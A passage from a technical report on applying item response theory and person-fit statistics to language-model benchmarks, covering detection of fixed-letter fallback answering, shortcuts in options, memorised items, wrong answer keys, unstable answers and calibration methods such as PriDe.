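| D | 4 and 7 | 8 | 1.76 | 2.57 | −1.87 | −2.47 | 2.5% |

An evaluator would probably flag the model that always answers B and the one that always answers D, but pass the ones that always answer A or always answer C. All four follow the same kind of rule and get the same score. They differ only in how difficult the items keyed to their letter happen to be.

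The percentages in the last column do not depend on the ability estimate, because in the Rasch model the total score contains all the information about ability. In *The Many Null Distributions of Person Fit Indices*, Molenaar and Hoijtink (1990) recommend this kind of comparison among patterns with the same total score. They point out that the distribution of a person-fit statistic among normal respondents changes considerably with ability, so a single cutoff can mislead.

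### Snijders's correction for estimated ability

If an evaluator knew a respondent's true ability and the test was long, l_z would follow the standard normal distribution, and values below −1.645 would occur 5% of the time. In practice, the evaluator estimates ability from the same answers used to compute l_z. A lucky correct answer raises the estimate, which makes that answer look less surprising. So l_z varies less than the normal distribution predicts, even on very long tests, and an evaluator who uses the −1.645 cutoff misses some unusual respondents.

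Tom Snijders worked out a correction in 2001, and the corrected statistic is usually written l_z*. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it in a simpler way. When the ability estimate is the one that makes the answers most probable, the numerator stays the same and the variance becomes

sum of P_i(1 − P_i)w_i² − (sum of P_i′w_i)²/I,

where P_i′ is the slope of item i's curve at the estimated ability and I is the Fisher information of the whole test. The subtracted term is the variation that the ability estimate has absorbed. The same correction works for infit, outfit and other statistics that are weighted sums of X_i − P_i.

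In the eight-item example, the correction lowers the variance from 2.00 to 1.15. For the model that always answers C, l_z changes from −0.46 to −0.60. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value below −0.46 is 32%, and the chance of one below −0.60 is 27%, which matches the exact figure.

The correction works less well for the model that always answers B. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value below −2.47 is 0.7%, but the exact chance is 2.5%. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) explain in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that with few items, l_z* has a long negative tail, so strict cutoffs produce too many false alarms. They combined Snijders's correction with three adjustments for this skew, and the new versions kept false alarms under control in simulations of 12, 36 and 72 items. In their plot for 500 items, the distribution is already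 very close to normal, so the skew matters for small benchmarks and small groups of items but hardly for all of MMLU.

### False alarms from a wrong IRT model

These probabilities depend on the curves being right. Suppose the true discrimination of the eight items is 1, but the evaluator has fitted curves with a discrimination of 2. The fitted curves imply that only 4.9% of respondents with two right answers should make four or more Guttman errors, but 27% would. These ordinary respondents would look suspicious because the evaluator expects a sharper division between easy and hard items than there is.

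Leaving out the guessing parameter has a similar effect on weak models. They then answer many more hard items correctly than the curve predicts, whether they spread their guesses evenly across the options or always answer C.

*Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* showed by simulation that, with the wrong IRT model, the false-alarm rate could be close to its intended value over all respondents and still be far too high at particular levels of ability. This was most likely for respondents with extreme abilities. In a panel of language models, the weakest models also resort to fixed answer strategies most often, so an evaluator should check the false-alarm rate separately for them, for instance by simulating weak models that guess evenly among the options.

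### Why a fallback can go unnoticed

A person-fit statistic can still miss a fallback even when the item response curves are correct and the benchmark has many items. For example, a model might solve the 40 easiest items on a 100-item benchmark and answer C on the other 60. If the correct answers to those 60 are spread evenly over four options, 15 of them are C, so the model gets those 15 right and scores 55 in total.

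The model's Guttman errors are all among the 60 hard items, since it answered every easy item correctly. Its 15 right and 45 wrong answers on the hard items form 675 right-wrong pairs. If the C-keyed items are spread randomly across the difficulty ranking, the right answer is on the harder item in about half of these pairs, giving about 338 errors. The maximum for a model with 55 right and 45 wrong answers is 55 × 45 = 2,475.

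A model that solves the same 40 items, guesses evenly on the other 60 and happens to get 15 of them right also makes 338 errors on average. Its error count has the same distribution, because in both cases the successes are a random 15 of the 60. No statistic that uses only difficulty and correctness can therefore tell the two models apart in a single run. If a particular key has its C-keyed items bunched among the hardest of the 60, the always-C fallback stands out, but they are just as likely to be bunched among the easiest, which makes the fallback look unusually orderly.

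Both models may even appear to fit too well. Suppose the 40 easy items have difficulty −1, the 60 hard items have difficulty 1, and every item has discrimination 1. A model with 55 right answers then has an estimated ability of 0.48, so its predicted chance of answering correctly is 81% on each easy item and 37% on each hard one. The model got all of the easy items right but only 25% of the hard ones. Its infit is 0.67 and its l_z is +3.6, both of which mean that its answers are more regular than predicted. An evaluator who looked only for erratic patterns would not flag it.

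Splitting the hard items by key position reveals the fallback. The model with the fallback gets all 15 items keyed C right and none of the other 45. If a model that guessed evenly among the options got 15 of the 60 right, the chance that they would be exactly the C-keyed items is about 1 in 53 trillion. A useful person-fit test for language models must therefore compare groups of items defined by key position.

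### Comparing ability on two sets of items

Comparing raw accuracies could mislead if the C-keyed items are easier than the others. It is better to compare the abilities estimated from each group of items. Psychometricians have tests for this because they often want to know whether a person did suspiciously well on leaked questions. *Higher-Order Asymptotics and Its Application to Testing the Equality of the Examinee* (Sinharay and Jensen, 2018) improves on earlier tests, and *Documentation for the ScoreDiff R Function* (Sinharay, 2019) describes free software that runs them.

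The evaluator applies the method to a suspected fallback on C by putting the C-keyed items in set 2 and all the others in set 1. The evaluator then estimates the model's ability separately from set 1 (θ₁), set 2 (θ₂) and all the items (θ). The hypothesis is that one ability explains both sets.

The *Wald statistic* divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

Z = (θ₂ − θ₁)/√(V₁ + V₂),

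where V₁ and V₂ are the estimated variances of θ₁ and θ₂. The *signed likelihood ratio* instead measures how much better two abilities explain the answers than one does:

L = ±√(2 × (l₁(θ₁) + l₂(θ₂) − l(θ))).

Here l₁, l₂ and l are the log-likelihoods for set 1, set 2 and all the items. The sign is positive if θ₂ is larger. If one ability explains both sets, Z and L approximately follow a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who tests each of four letters needs a threshold of about 2.24 to keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%.

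Sinharay and Jensen's version adjusts L to make the normal approximation more accurate, and it did somewhat better than the older tests in their simulations. It is valid for the two-parameter model and simpler ones such as the Rasch model. For models with a guessing parameter, Sinharay recommends using only Z and L.

In the 100-item example, suppose the key of the 40 easy items is also balanced. The model with the fallback then gets 25 of 25 right in set 2 and 30 of 75 in set 1. The ability estimate from set 1 is −0.28. Set 2 gives no finite estimate, because the probability of a perfect score keeps rising with ability. The signed likelihood ratio can still be computed, because the log-likelihood of a perfect score approaches zero as ability increases, and its value is 6.5. The comparable model that guesses evenly might get 14 of 25 and 41 of 75, which gives a ratio of about 0.1.

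The Wald statistic requires a finite ability estimate. *Weighted likelihood estimation*, which corrects a bias in the usual method, provides one even for a perfect score. It gives abilities of 4.5 for set 2 and −0.27 for set 1, but the estimate for set 2 has a standard error of about 1.5, so the Wald statistic is only 3.2. According to Sinharay, the Wald and likelihood ratio statistics are typically within about 0.2 of each other. But they diverge for near-perfect scores, which a strong fallback produces, so the likelihood ratio is the better choice for such scores.

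The test can be applied to some results from earlier in this report. Without the simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 33 of the 48 water-chemistry questions whose answer was C and 41 of the other 152. If all the questions were equally difficult, the two groups would imply abilities 1.8 units apart, with a Wald statistic of 4.9. Difficulty could explain this gap only if the C questions were much easier on average. Running other models on the questions would show whether they are.

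The test has little power for very strong models because they make few errors. If a model misses eight of 100 items and none of the eight is keyed C, it may well be falling back on C when unsure. But if the key is balanced and the errors are random, there is still a 9% chance that none of the eight is keyed C. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a larger or harder benchmark.

### Answer effects in 1,348 models

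The two-set test examines one model at a time. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted something similar to a whole leaderboard. They used the right-or-wrong records of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their *latent space item response model* gives every language model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map. The log-odds of success are

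ability + easiness of the item − distance between the language model and the item.

Items close together on the map favour the same language models. Although the fitting method was not given the correct answers, items from the same task often formed separate groups according to whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". On a scale where 0 is the score expected from random grouping and 1 is perfect grouping by correct answer, the yes-or-no items scored 0.96, the true-or-false items 0.89 and the items with letter answers 0.37.

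The clearest cases came from Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth. BgGPT, a model with 27 billion parameters, was right on all 122 items whose correct answer was "yes" and on none of the 128 whose correct answer was "no". Hebrew-Gemma, with 11 billion parameters, did the reverse. Their accuracies of 48.8% and 51.2% resemble random guessing. The records don't include the models' answers, but these results would occur if BgGPT always answered "yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "no". If the items were equally difficult, the signed likelihood ratio for BgGPT would be 18.6.

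Luo and colleagues then added a separate effect for each language model on each of 41 correct answers, such as "yes", "B" or a number. A positive effect for "yes" means the language model does better on items whose correct answer is "yes" than the rest of its record predicts. Adding these effects reduced the grouping of yes-or-no items on the map from 0.96 to 0.37, and letting them differ between tasks reduced it to 0.11.

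Leaving the answer effects out of the scores changed the rankings. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Without the answer effects, the Phi model dropped from 396th to 814th place, and the Llama model rose from 344th to 97th.

Those changes in rank are weaker evidence about the two models than they seem, because they depend on a convention. Raising a model's ability and lowering all its answer effects by the same amount does not change any prediction, so Luo and colleagues make each model's effects average zero over the 41 answers. Of these answers, 17 are numbers from a single counting task with 250 items. Removing the effects therefore gives that task about 41% of the weight in the ability estimate, although it makes up 4% of the benchmark.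 The DeepSeek model was right on 61% of the counting items and the Phi model on 39%, which probably explains part of the change. If the effects averaged zero over the items instead, removing the effects would not change any rank.

A smaller experiment also counts against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. Luo and colleagues ran 17 open models on 2,399 items and scored them either by the probability of each option's letter or by the probability of its full text. The letter-scored ranking correlated at 0.98 with the text-scored ranking before they added letter effects to the letter-scored data, and at 0.88 afterwards. The answer effects help evaluators find models like BgGPT and then inspect their individual answers, but subtracting the effects doesn't necessarily produce a better score.

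An answer effect does not have to come from a preference for a fixed letter. When researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in place, 18 models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time. An effect for items whose correct answer is B can combine preferences for the letter and the position with real differences in the items' content.

### Answers that are too regular

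Person-fit research mostly concerns people whose answers are too erratic, but language models' answers can also be too predictable. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer a Korean survey as 1,300 invented adults. Its 14 items ask about digital skills, each with four answers from "not at all" to "very much". They compared the results with the answers of 6,245 real respondents, which they had used to fit the Rasch curves.

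Infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 items, compared with an average of 0.88 for simulated respondents who fitted the curves. The other two items, both about scanning for malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78 because they were much harder in the language model's answers than in people's. When the researchers generated answers for 200 of the invented adults three times, the answers varied only about a third as much as the human curves implied.

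These values are for items, not respondents, and a self-report survey has no right answers, so the study can't show how common overly regular patterns are on benchmarks. But the study and the infit of 0.67 in the 100-item example both suggest checking for unusually low values as well as high ones. Repeated runs can also help, because a model that always answers C when it is stuck gets the same hard items right every time, whereas one that guesses evenly among the options gets different ones right if it samples afresh in each run.

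Song and Hong also fitted new curves to the language model's own answers, and the low infit disappeared. The new curves accounted for the regularity through item difficulties that were spread much more widely. Whether an answer pattern looks unusual therefore depends on whose answers the evaluator used to fit the curves.

### The reference group

Person-fit statistics have separated language models from people. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, wanted to detect students who use chatbots in multiple-choice tests. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 22-item chemistry test and a 20-item mathematics section of a university entrance exam, with 20 runs each. They mixed each chatbot's runs with real students' answers and calculated four statistics based on the items' order of difficulty,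 including the number of Guttman errors.

When chatbot runs made up 5% of the sample, all four statistics were clearly higher for the chatbots than for the students on both tests. The chatbots tended to miss different items than the students did, but the tests included images and formulas, and the researchers counted skipped questions as wrong. These could explain the difference, so it is not evidence of a fixed answer. The 20 runs of one chatbot are also far from independent, so the study's significance levels overstate the evidence.

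Most differences remained significant when chatbot runs made up 10% of the sample, but most did not at 25% (20 runs and 60 students). The statistics rank questions by difficulty using the whole sample, so as the share of chatbot runs grew, the chatbots' own answers had more influence on the ranking they were judged against. The simple count of Guttman errors was least affected.

This problem is extreme in a panel made up entirely of language models. If enough of the models always answer C, items 2 and 5 in the eight-item example become the easiest in the data, and an always-C model has no Guttman errors. Its H^T also rises, from 0.33 against the seven orderly models to 0.47 with one more always-C model in the panel and 0.70 with five more. The shared habit also weakens the two-set test, because it makes the C-keyed items look easier and so lowers the ability implied by success on them.

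Because many models are variants of a few originals, one widely copied model's answer strategy can dominate a panel of models without being common among independently trained ones. When testing a model, an evaluator should at least exclude related models from the data used to estimate item difficulties.

Psychometricians have tried to keep unusual respondents from distorting the curves. One method is to remove the respondents who fit worst, refit the curves and repeat, but this fails when an answering habit is so common that respondents who share it fit well. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* instead adds a separate class for the suspected response pattern while fitting the curves. For language models, there could be one class for each constant answer. A model that gives a constant answer only on hard items would not belong fully to any of these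 classes, so each class would also need to allow for items the model solves.

An evaluator can get cleaner difficulty estimates by reordering the options. The panel answers every item four times, with the correct option in a different position each time. A model that always picks C gets every item right exactly once, so it can't make one item look easier than another. The evaluator can then use these estimates to apply the two-set test to a model's ordinary run.

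Without extra runs, the evaluator can group items by the position of the correct answer and compare the groups' average difficulties, just as with guessing parameters. If the test's developers placed the correct answers at random, a large gap suggests that the models share a habit of favoring some positions.

Human results, where they exist, would also be free of the panel's habits. But people and language models find different things difficult, as Strugatski and Alexandron's results show. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* looks for the items responsible by testing whether an item is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. If item difficulties are estimated from human results, a language model may have a poor person fit simply because it can't read a diagram. Comparing its fit across key positions removes most of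 that problem, since questions with diagrams should be about equally common whether the key is A, B, C or D.

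## Telling fixed strategies from shortcuts, memorised answers, wrong keys and unstable answers

A model that falls back on C scores too well on C-keyed items and too badly on the rest. But an inflated score or an odd pattern of right and wrong answers can also arise because the options give the answer away, the model has memorised the items, the answer key contains errors, or the model's answers change for no good reason. To find the cause, an evaluator can reorder the options, remove the question, reword the item or change the key, making only one change at a time.

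### Answers from the options alone

A *shortcut* is a cue in the options that lets a model find the correct option without the question. Researchers look for shortcuts by showing a model the options alone. Ovcharov recounts that Balepur and colleagues did this with three datasets in 2024, and that the models beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports similar results for later models, which all scored well above chance. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, without seeing them.

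Reordering the options doesn't expose a shortcut, because a model using one picks an option by its content, wherever it appears. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 every Ukrainian exam item with the options in eight random orders. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time, and on 1,419 items it was right in all eight orders. A model that always gives the same letter would be right in all eight on about 0.2 items in the whole set, so Haiku's answers must have depended on something in the correct options.

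Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Filtering a benchmark with one model therefore doesn't remove the shortcuts that a stronger model can use. The style of the options also affects whether models can answer without the question. LEXam, a set of law exam questions, has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. These options carry no information when the question is hidden, and models scored at chance.

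Answering without seeing the question may not always be illegitimate. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and use knowledge of what is recyclable to pick the can.

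To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues asked three strong models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. A language model judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation set.

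The rule is sensible but can err in both directions. A model might pick the odd one out and only afterwards invent a question to suit it, and having the right answer makes the right question easier to guess. In the other direction, one Ukrainian item contrasts "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the Civil Code, with "various everyday transactions". A model that recognises the real phrase has some legal knowledge even if it can't guess the question. This is fair evidence that the model knows the wording of the law but poor evidence that it can apply the law to a case, so whether it should earn credit depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

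Success without the question also doesn't prove that the model ignores the question when it is there. On ARC and MMLU, *Test-Time Reasoners* found large gaps between accuracy with and without the question. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the gap was small for some models answering without reasoning, so their ordinary scores there may depend heavily on the options. One remedy is to have the model reason before it sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options only when models did this.

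### Memorised items

When a benchmark is contaminated, the effect of reordering the options depends on what the model memorised. If it memorised the text of the correct option, it still chooses that option wherever it appears, as would a model that knew the answer.

A model that has memorised the correct letter for each item keeps giving that letter after the options move, which looks like a fixed strategy. It also gets the same score as a model that always answers C, since each is right in one of an item's four rotations. But the model that always answers C is right when the correct option is at C, while the one that memorised the letters is right when the options are in their published order. The memorised letters also vary from item to item and match the published key.

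Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, used option order to detect memorised items. They computed the probability a model gives to the full text of an item with its options in each of the 24 possible orders, and flagged the item if the published order had the highest probability. To test this rule, they trained Llama 2 7B on 500 MMLU items, then applied the rule to those items and 500 others. It classified 71.0% of the items correctly after one training pass and 90.9% after ten.

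After ten training passes, the test also flagged about 15% of the items that Ni and colleagues had not trained on, compared with the 4% expected if the published order came first only by luck. One possible reason is that some orders are more natural than others, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Llama 2 might also have seen some of these public items before the experiment.

Removing part of the question works less well. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, trained four models on 300 items, then tested them on those items mixed with 300 they had not seen in that training. One test kept only the last seven words of each question and flagged the item if the model still answered correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of leaked items found, ranged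 from 50.5% to 71.0%. Flagging every item would have scored 66.7%, and the test scored lower than that in four of eight experiments. Checking whether the model could reproduce the text of the options scored between 81.9% and 100%.

Changing the wording is the most common approach. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared each item with a paraphrase of it, using existing records for 47 public models on four benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

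gap = accuracy on the original items − accuracy on the paraphrases.

They then subtracted the gap of a clean reference model, because a paraphrase can be harder than the original for any model. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a text, clean models had a gap of about 21 points.

Xiao and Cheng tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and −1.2 for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training set. The method missed the models trained on the paraphrases, whose gap averaged −9.1.

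The public models' rankings on the original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A second set of newly written items confirmed an advantage in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination mostly raises all the scores together without changing the ranking.

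The evidence for the ranking is better than the evidence for uniform inflation. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect contamination that all models share equally. The models they tested are also fairly old and don't include reasoning models.

Comparing scores on original and paraphrased items can also miss most of the gain from training on leaked items. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 mathematics items. Relative to items that had not been leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The comparison would therefore detect only the remaining 6 points, missing an estimated 76% of the gain (uncertainty range 50% to 113%).

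A ranking by paraphrases can therefore still contain much of the effect of memorisation, which makes the correlation of 0.997 less reassuring. The newly written items are a better check. Their ranking correlated with the original ranking at 0.972 overall, but at only 0.862 on HellaSwag. Some of the difference must come from using different items.

Balepur and colleagues also found little effect on rankings. They searched the web for items from 12 benchmarks and found 45% of their MMLU sample online. Ten models averaged 85% on those items and 75% on the others, though the items online may be easier. Removing every item found online from the 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of the ten models.

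A habit of choosing one letter can produce a high guessing parameter, which has also been proposed as a sign of contamination. It can't easily produce an accuracy gap between an item and its paraphrase, because a model that always answers C gets both versions right or both wrong if the options keep their order.

### Wrong answer keys

If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. Land and Bikel look for such items by asking whether stronger models agree with the key more often or less often. In the four-parameter model, they fix the upper limit d at 1 and then at 0. With d = 1, this is the three-parameter curve, which rises with ability. With d = 0, it becomes

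P = c × (1 − two-parameter curve),

which falls from c toward 0 as ability increases.

For each item, Land and Bikel fit both versions to the answers of their 114 models and subtract the first version's log-likelihood from the second's. A positive difference means stronger models tend to reject the key.

The method flagged 874 items across seven benchmarks. Among the 200 with the largest differences, excluding those with no single best answer, the key was wrong 95% of the time. In one flagged item, the answer marked as best included the claim that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The method needs a fairly large panel of models. Precision in the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

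The 95% figure has two limits. GPT-5.4 labelled the wrong keys after reading other models' arguments, so its labels could repeat those models' mistakes. And only 32 of the 874 flagged items come from ordinary four-option science and mathematics benchmarks. The rest come from benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of several chatbot replies, and errors in the key are much more common there.

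A very convincing distractor can also produce a false alarm. Weak models may choose almost at random while stronger ones all choose the same wrong option, so agreement with a correct key drops as ability rises. Land and Bikel think this explains the six flagged items from GPQA Diamond, whose keys they treat as correct because experts had checked them. A flag is therefore a reason to review the item before changing its key.

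Wrong keys can make a good model look aberrant in a person-fit test. Suppose most of the models used to estimate difficulty share the mistake in the key. The item then looks easy, with a difficulty of −1, for example. With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 2 should match the key 95% of the time. If it gives the true answer instead, that item contributes about 20 to the sum behind outfit, compared with an expected contribution of 1. Five such items among 100 would raise the model's outfit from about 1 to 1.95. An evaluator might then suspect the model of guessing, even though it answered those five items correctly.

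Correcting the keys would bring the outfit back to about 0.95. It would change little for a model with a fixed answer, whose letter counts don't depend on the key. Wrong keys could resemble a letter preference if most of them were the same letter, for example because a program had filled in A for every missing answer. Strong models would then score badly on A-keyed items, and even the two-set ability test would flag these models. The remedy is to check whether the strong models agree on another option when they miss these items.

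Agreement with a wrong key can also be suspicious. Six of the 114 models were *reward models*, which developers use to score other models' replies. On the benchmarks of chatbot replies, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Random guessing would match about half of the wrong keys on items with two options, so luck is unlikely to explain the 78%. A letter preference can't explain it either, because a reward model scores each reply separately instead of picking a letter.

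Land and Bikel suggest that the model had seen benchmark items in training, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. The answers alone can't show which. Correcting a wrong key will lower the score of a model that memorised that key and raise the score of a model that gave the true answer.

### Answers that change for no good reason

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions and measured how the answers changed. The text was usually a 10,000-token string of made-up words. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten different texts.

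For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the success rate without the extra text from the rate with it. The average of these changes is the change in accuracy, and their average size, ignoring sign, is the *instability*. Chance alone would make the instability greater than zero even if the text had no effect. On a question that a model gets right half the time, for example, the success rates of two sets of 20 answers differ by about 13 percentage points on average. They therefore estimated this chance component from the answers without extra text and subtracted it from the instability.

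The table gives the MMLU-Pro results in percentage points. The last column is the average drop on the 10% of questions where the text did the most harm.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
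| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but it did much worse on some questions and much better on others. On GPQA Diamond, though, the extra text raised Gemini's score by 8.5 points. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so the cause is not simply a set of badly written questions.

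In these results, models answered with no reasoning or as little as possible. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, but some questions were still affected.

Average accuracy may not reveal either a fixed strategy or instability. But unstable answers change even when the options stay in place, and there is no reason for the changes to favour one letter. An evaluator can check both by repeating the original prompt, as Satla and Nagaraj did, and counting the letters among the changed answers.

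Instability and a letter preference can also combine. If irrelevant text makes a model less sure of an answer, it might fall back on the letter it tends to prefer. Zhang and colleagues don't report which letters the models changed to. They did find instability on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions have no options, so a letter preference can't be the whole explanation. Another language model reviewed GPT-5.4's answers to MMLU-Pro questions that became much harder for it, and classed 62% of the new errors as calculation mistakes, which also suggests a problem with working out the answer rather than choosing a letter.

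### Fallback in free text

The word "fallback" means something different in research on open-ended answers. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) uses "fallback behaviours" for what models produce under uncertainty. A model may repeat itself word for word, produce variations on its earlier text, or invent facts.

Ivgi and colleagues made models unsure by asking for more answers than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. In Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, small models mostly repeated earlier answers and larger ones invented new ones. For questions about made-up people, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Within a long list, models tended to move from correct answers to invented ones and then to repetition. Sampling answers more randomly reduced repetition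 but increased invention.

These behaviours differ from a fallback strategy for choosing an option. A model that invents a comic book title for a made-up artist still uses the question to supply the right type of answer, while a model that answers C because it is stuck doesn't use the question. Ivgi and colleagues' results therefore don't show that larger models are less likely to favour a letter, and an evaluator can't infer one behaviour from the other.

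Researchers later looked for patterns in invented answers. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied errors in which models mix irrelevant context into their answers, and attributed them to wrong generalisation from classes of things. Such errors can be regular and still depend on content. Zhang and colleagues' results show that newer models still invent answers when given irrelevant context. On SimpleQA questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points, wrong facts accounted for at least 96% of the errors that the extra text introduced or removed.

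### Predictions for each cause

The table describes items with a balanced answer key that are affected by only one cause. In a real benchmark, several causes can operate at once, so it is best to make all the changes on the same items and compare the individual answers.

| Cause | Options reordered | Question removed | Wording changed | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | Same letter or position on every affected item | Accuracy at chance, often with one dominant letter | Same letter, unless the new prompt brings out another default | Letter counts unchanged; score changes only if the key's letter shares do |
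| Shortcut in the options | Answer follows the option's content | Accuracy stays above chance in every order | Little change if only the question is reworded; a drop if new options lack the cue | Little change unless the cue pointed to a wrong key |
| Memorised answer | Text: answer follows the option. Letter: answer stays at the published letter, which varies by item | Accuracy may survive if the options are enough to recall the item | Accuracy falls, but much of the gain can remain | Model loses points where it memorised a wrong key |
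| Wrong key | Strong models keep choosing the same unkeyed option | Strong models agree less on that option | Strong models still reject the key | Strong models gain points |
| Unstable answers | Many changes, with no consistent letter | Accuracy near chance, with no consistent letter | Changes in both directions, often with similar average accuracy | Answers remain just as unstable |

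## Scores that give a fixed strategy no credit

An evaluator who has found a fallback strategy can try to remove it from the model's answers, choose a score that it can't raise, or report it alongside the score. Reordering the options helps with all three, so they are easy to confuse. But removing a model's preference for one option doesn't remove the credit it gets for guessing. A model that knows nothing and always answers C scores 25% on a balanced four-option key, and it still averages 25% if it guesses evenly instead.

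### Calibration with content-free prompts

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues corrected the answers of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). In one task, the prompt contained two film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review for GPT-3 to label. When the researchers replaced the new review with "N/A", GPT-3 should have given each label a probability of 50%, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%.

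To correct for this, they divided each label's probability on a real review by its probability on the null prompt, then chose the label with the larger result. If GPT-3 gives a review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", the results are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". In practice, they averaged the probabilities from three null prompts. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

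The method assumes that a null prompt brings out the same preference as a real item. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that this assumption can fail in tasks that ask whether one text supports another, because putting "N/A" in both places makes the texts match and biases the model toward saying yes. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that a single random English word worked better than "N/A" for the model GPT-J.

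The method can greatly reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes-or-no questions but fell by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four groups of MMLU subjects. In the humanities group, the total variation distance between the model's answers and an even spread rose from 0.125 to 0.534, so the correction created a much stronger preference than the one it was meant to remove.

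Bhatt and Ivanova's method uses real questions to estimate a model's preference for each answer letter. It averages each letter's log-probability over 100 questions in which each letter is correct equally often, then subtracts that average from the letter's log-probability on all other questions. The evaluator needs the answer key to choose the 100 questions. On MMLU, the method changed the accuracy of the same model and its instruction-tuned version by at most 0.7 points.

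### PriDe step by step

*PriDe*, Zheng and colleagues' method, also uses real questions but doesn't need the answer key. It assumes that a model's probability for a letter is proportional to the product of its *prior* for that letter and the probability it would give the option there without that prior. The prior combines label and position biases because the letters stay in their usual places.

The evaluator starts with a small sample of items, such as 5%, and asks the model each one in all K rotations of its options. For each letter, the evaluator averages the log probability that the model gives it across the rotations. Each option appears under each letter once, so the options' contents add the same amount to every letter's average, and any difference between letters comes from the prior. To get the prior, the evaluator exponentiates the averages and rescales them to sum to one.

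Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Its beliefs are 45% for Canberra, 30% for Sydney, 15% for Melbourne and 10% for Perth, and its prior is 40% for the letter C and 20% for each other letter.

| Options from A to D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, Perth | 34.6% | 11.5% | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| Perth, Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney | 8.7% | 39.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
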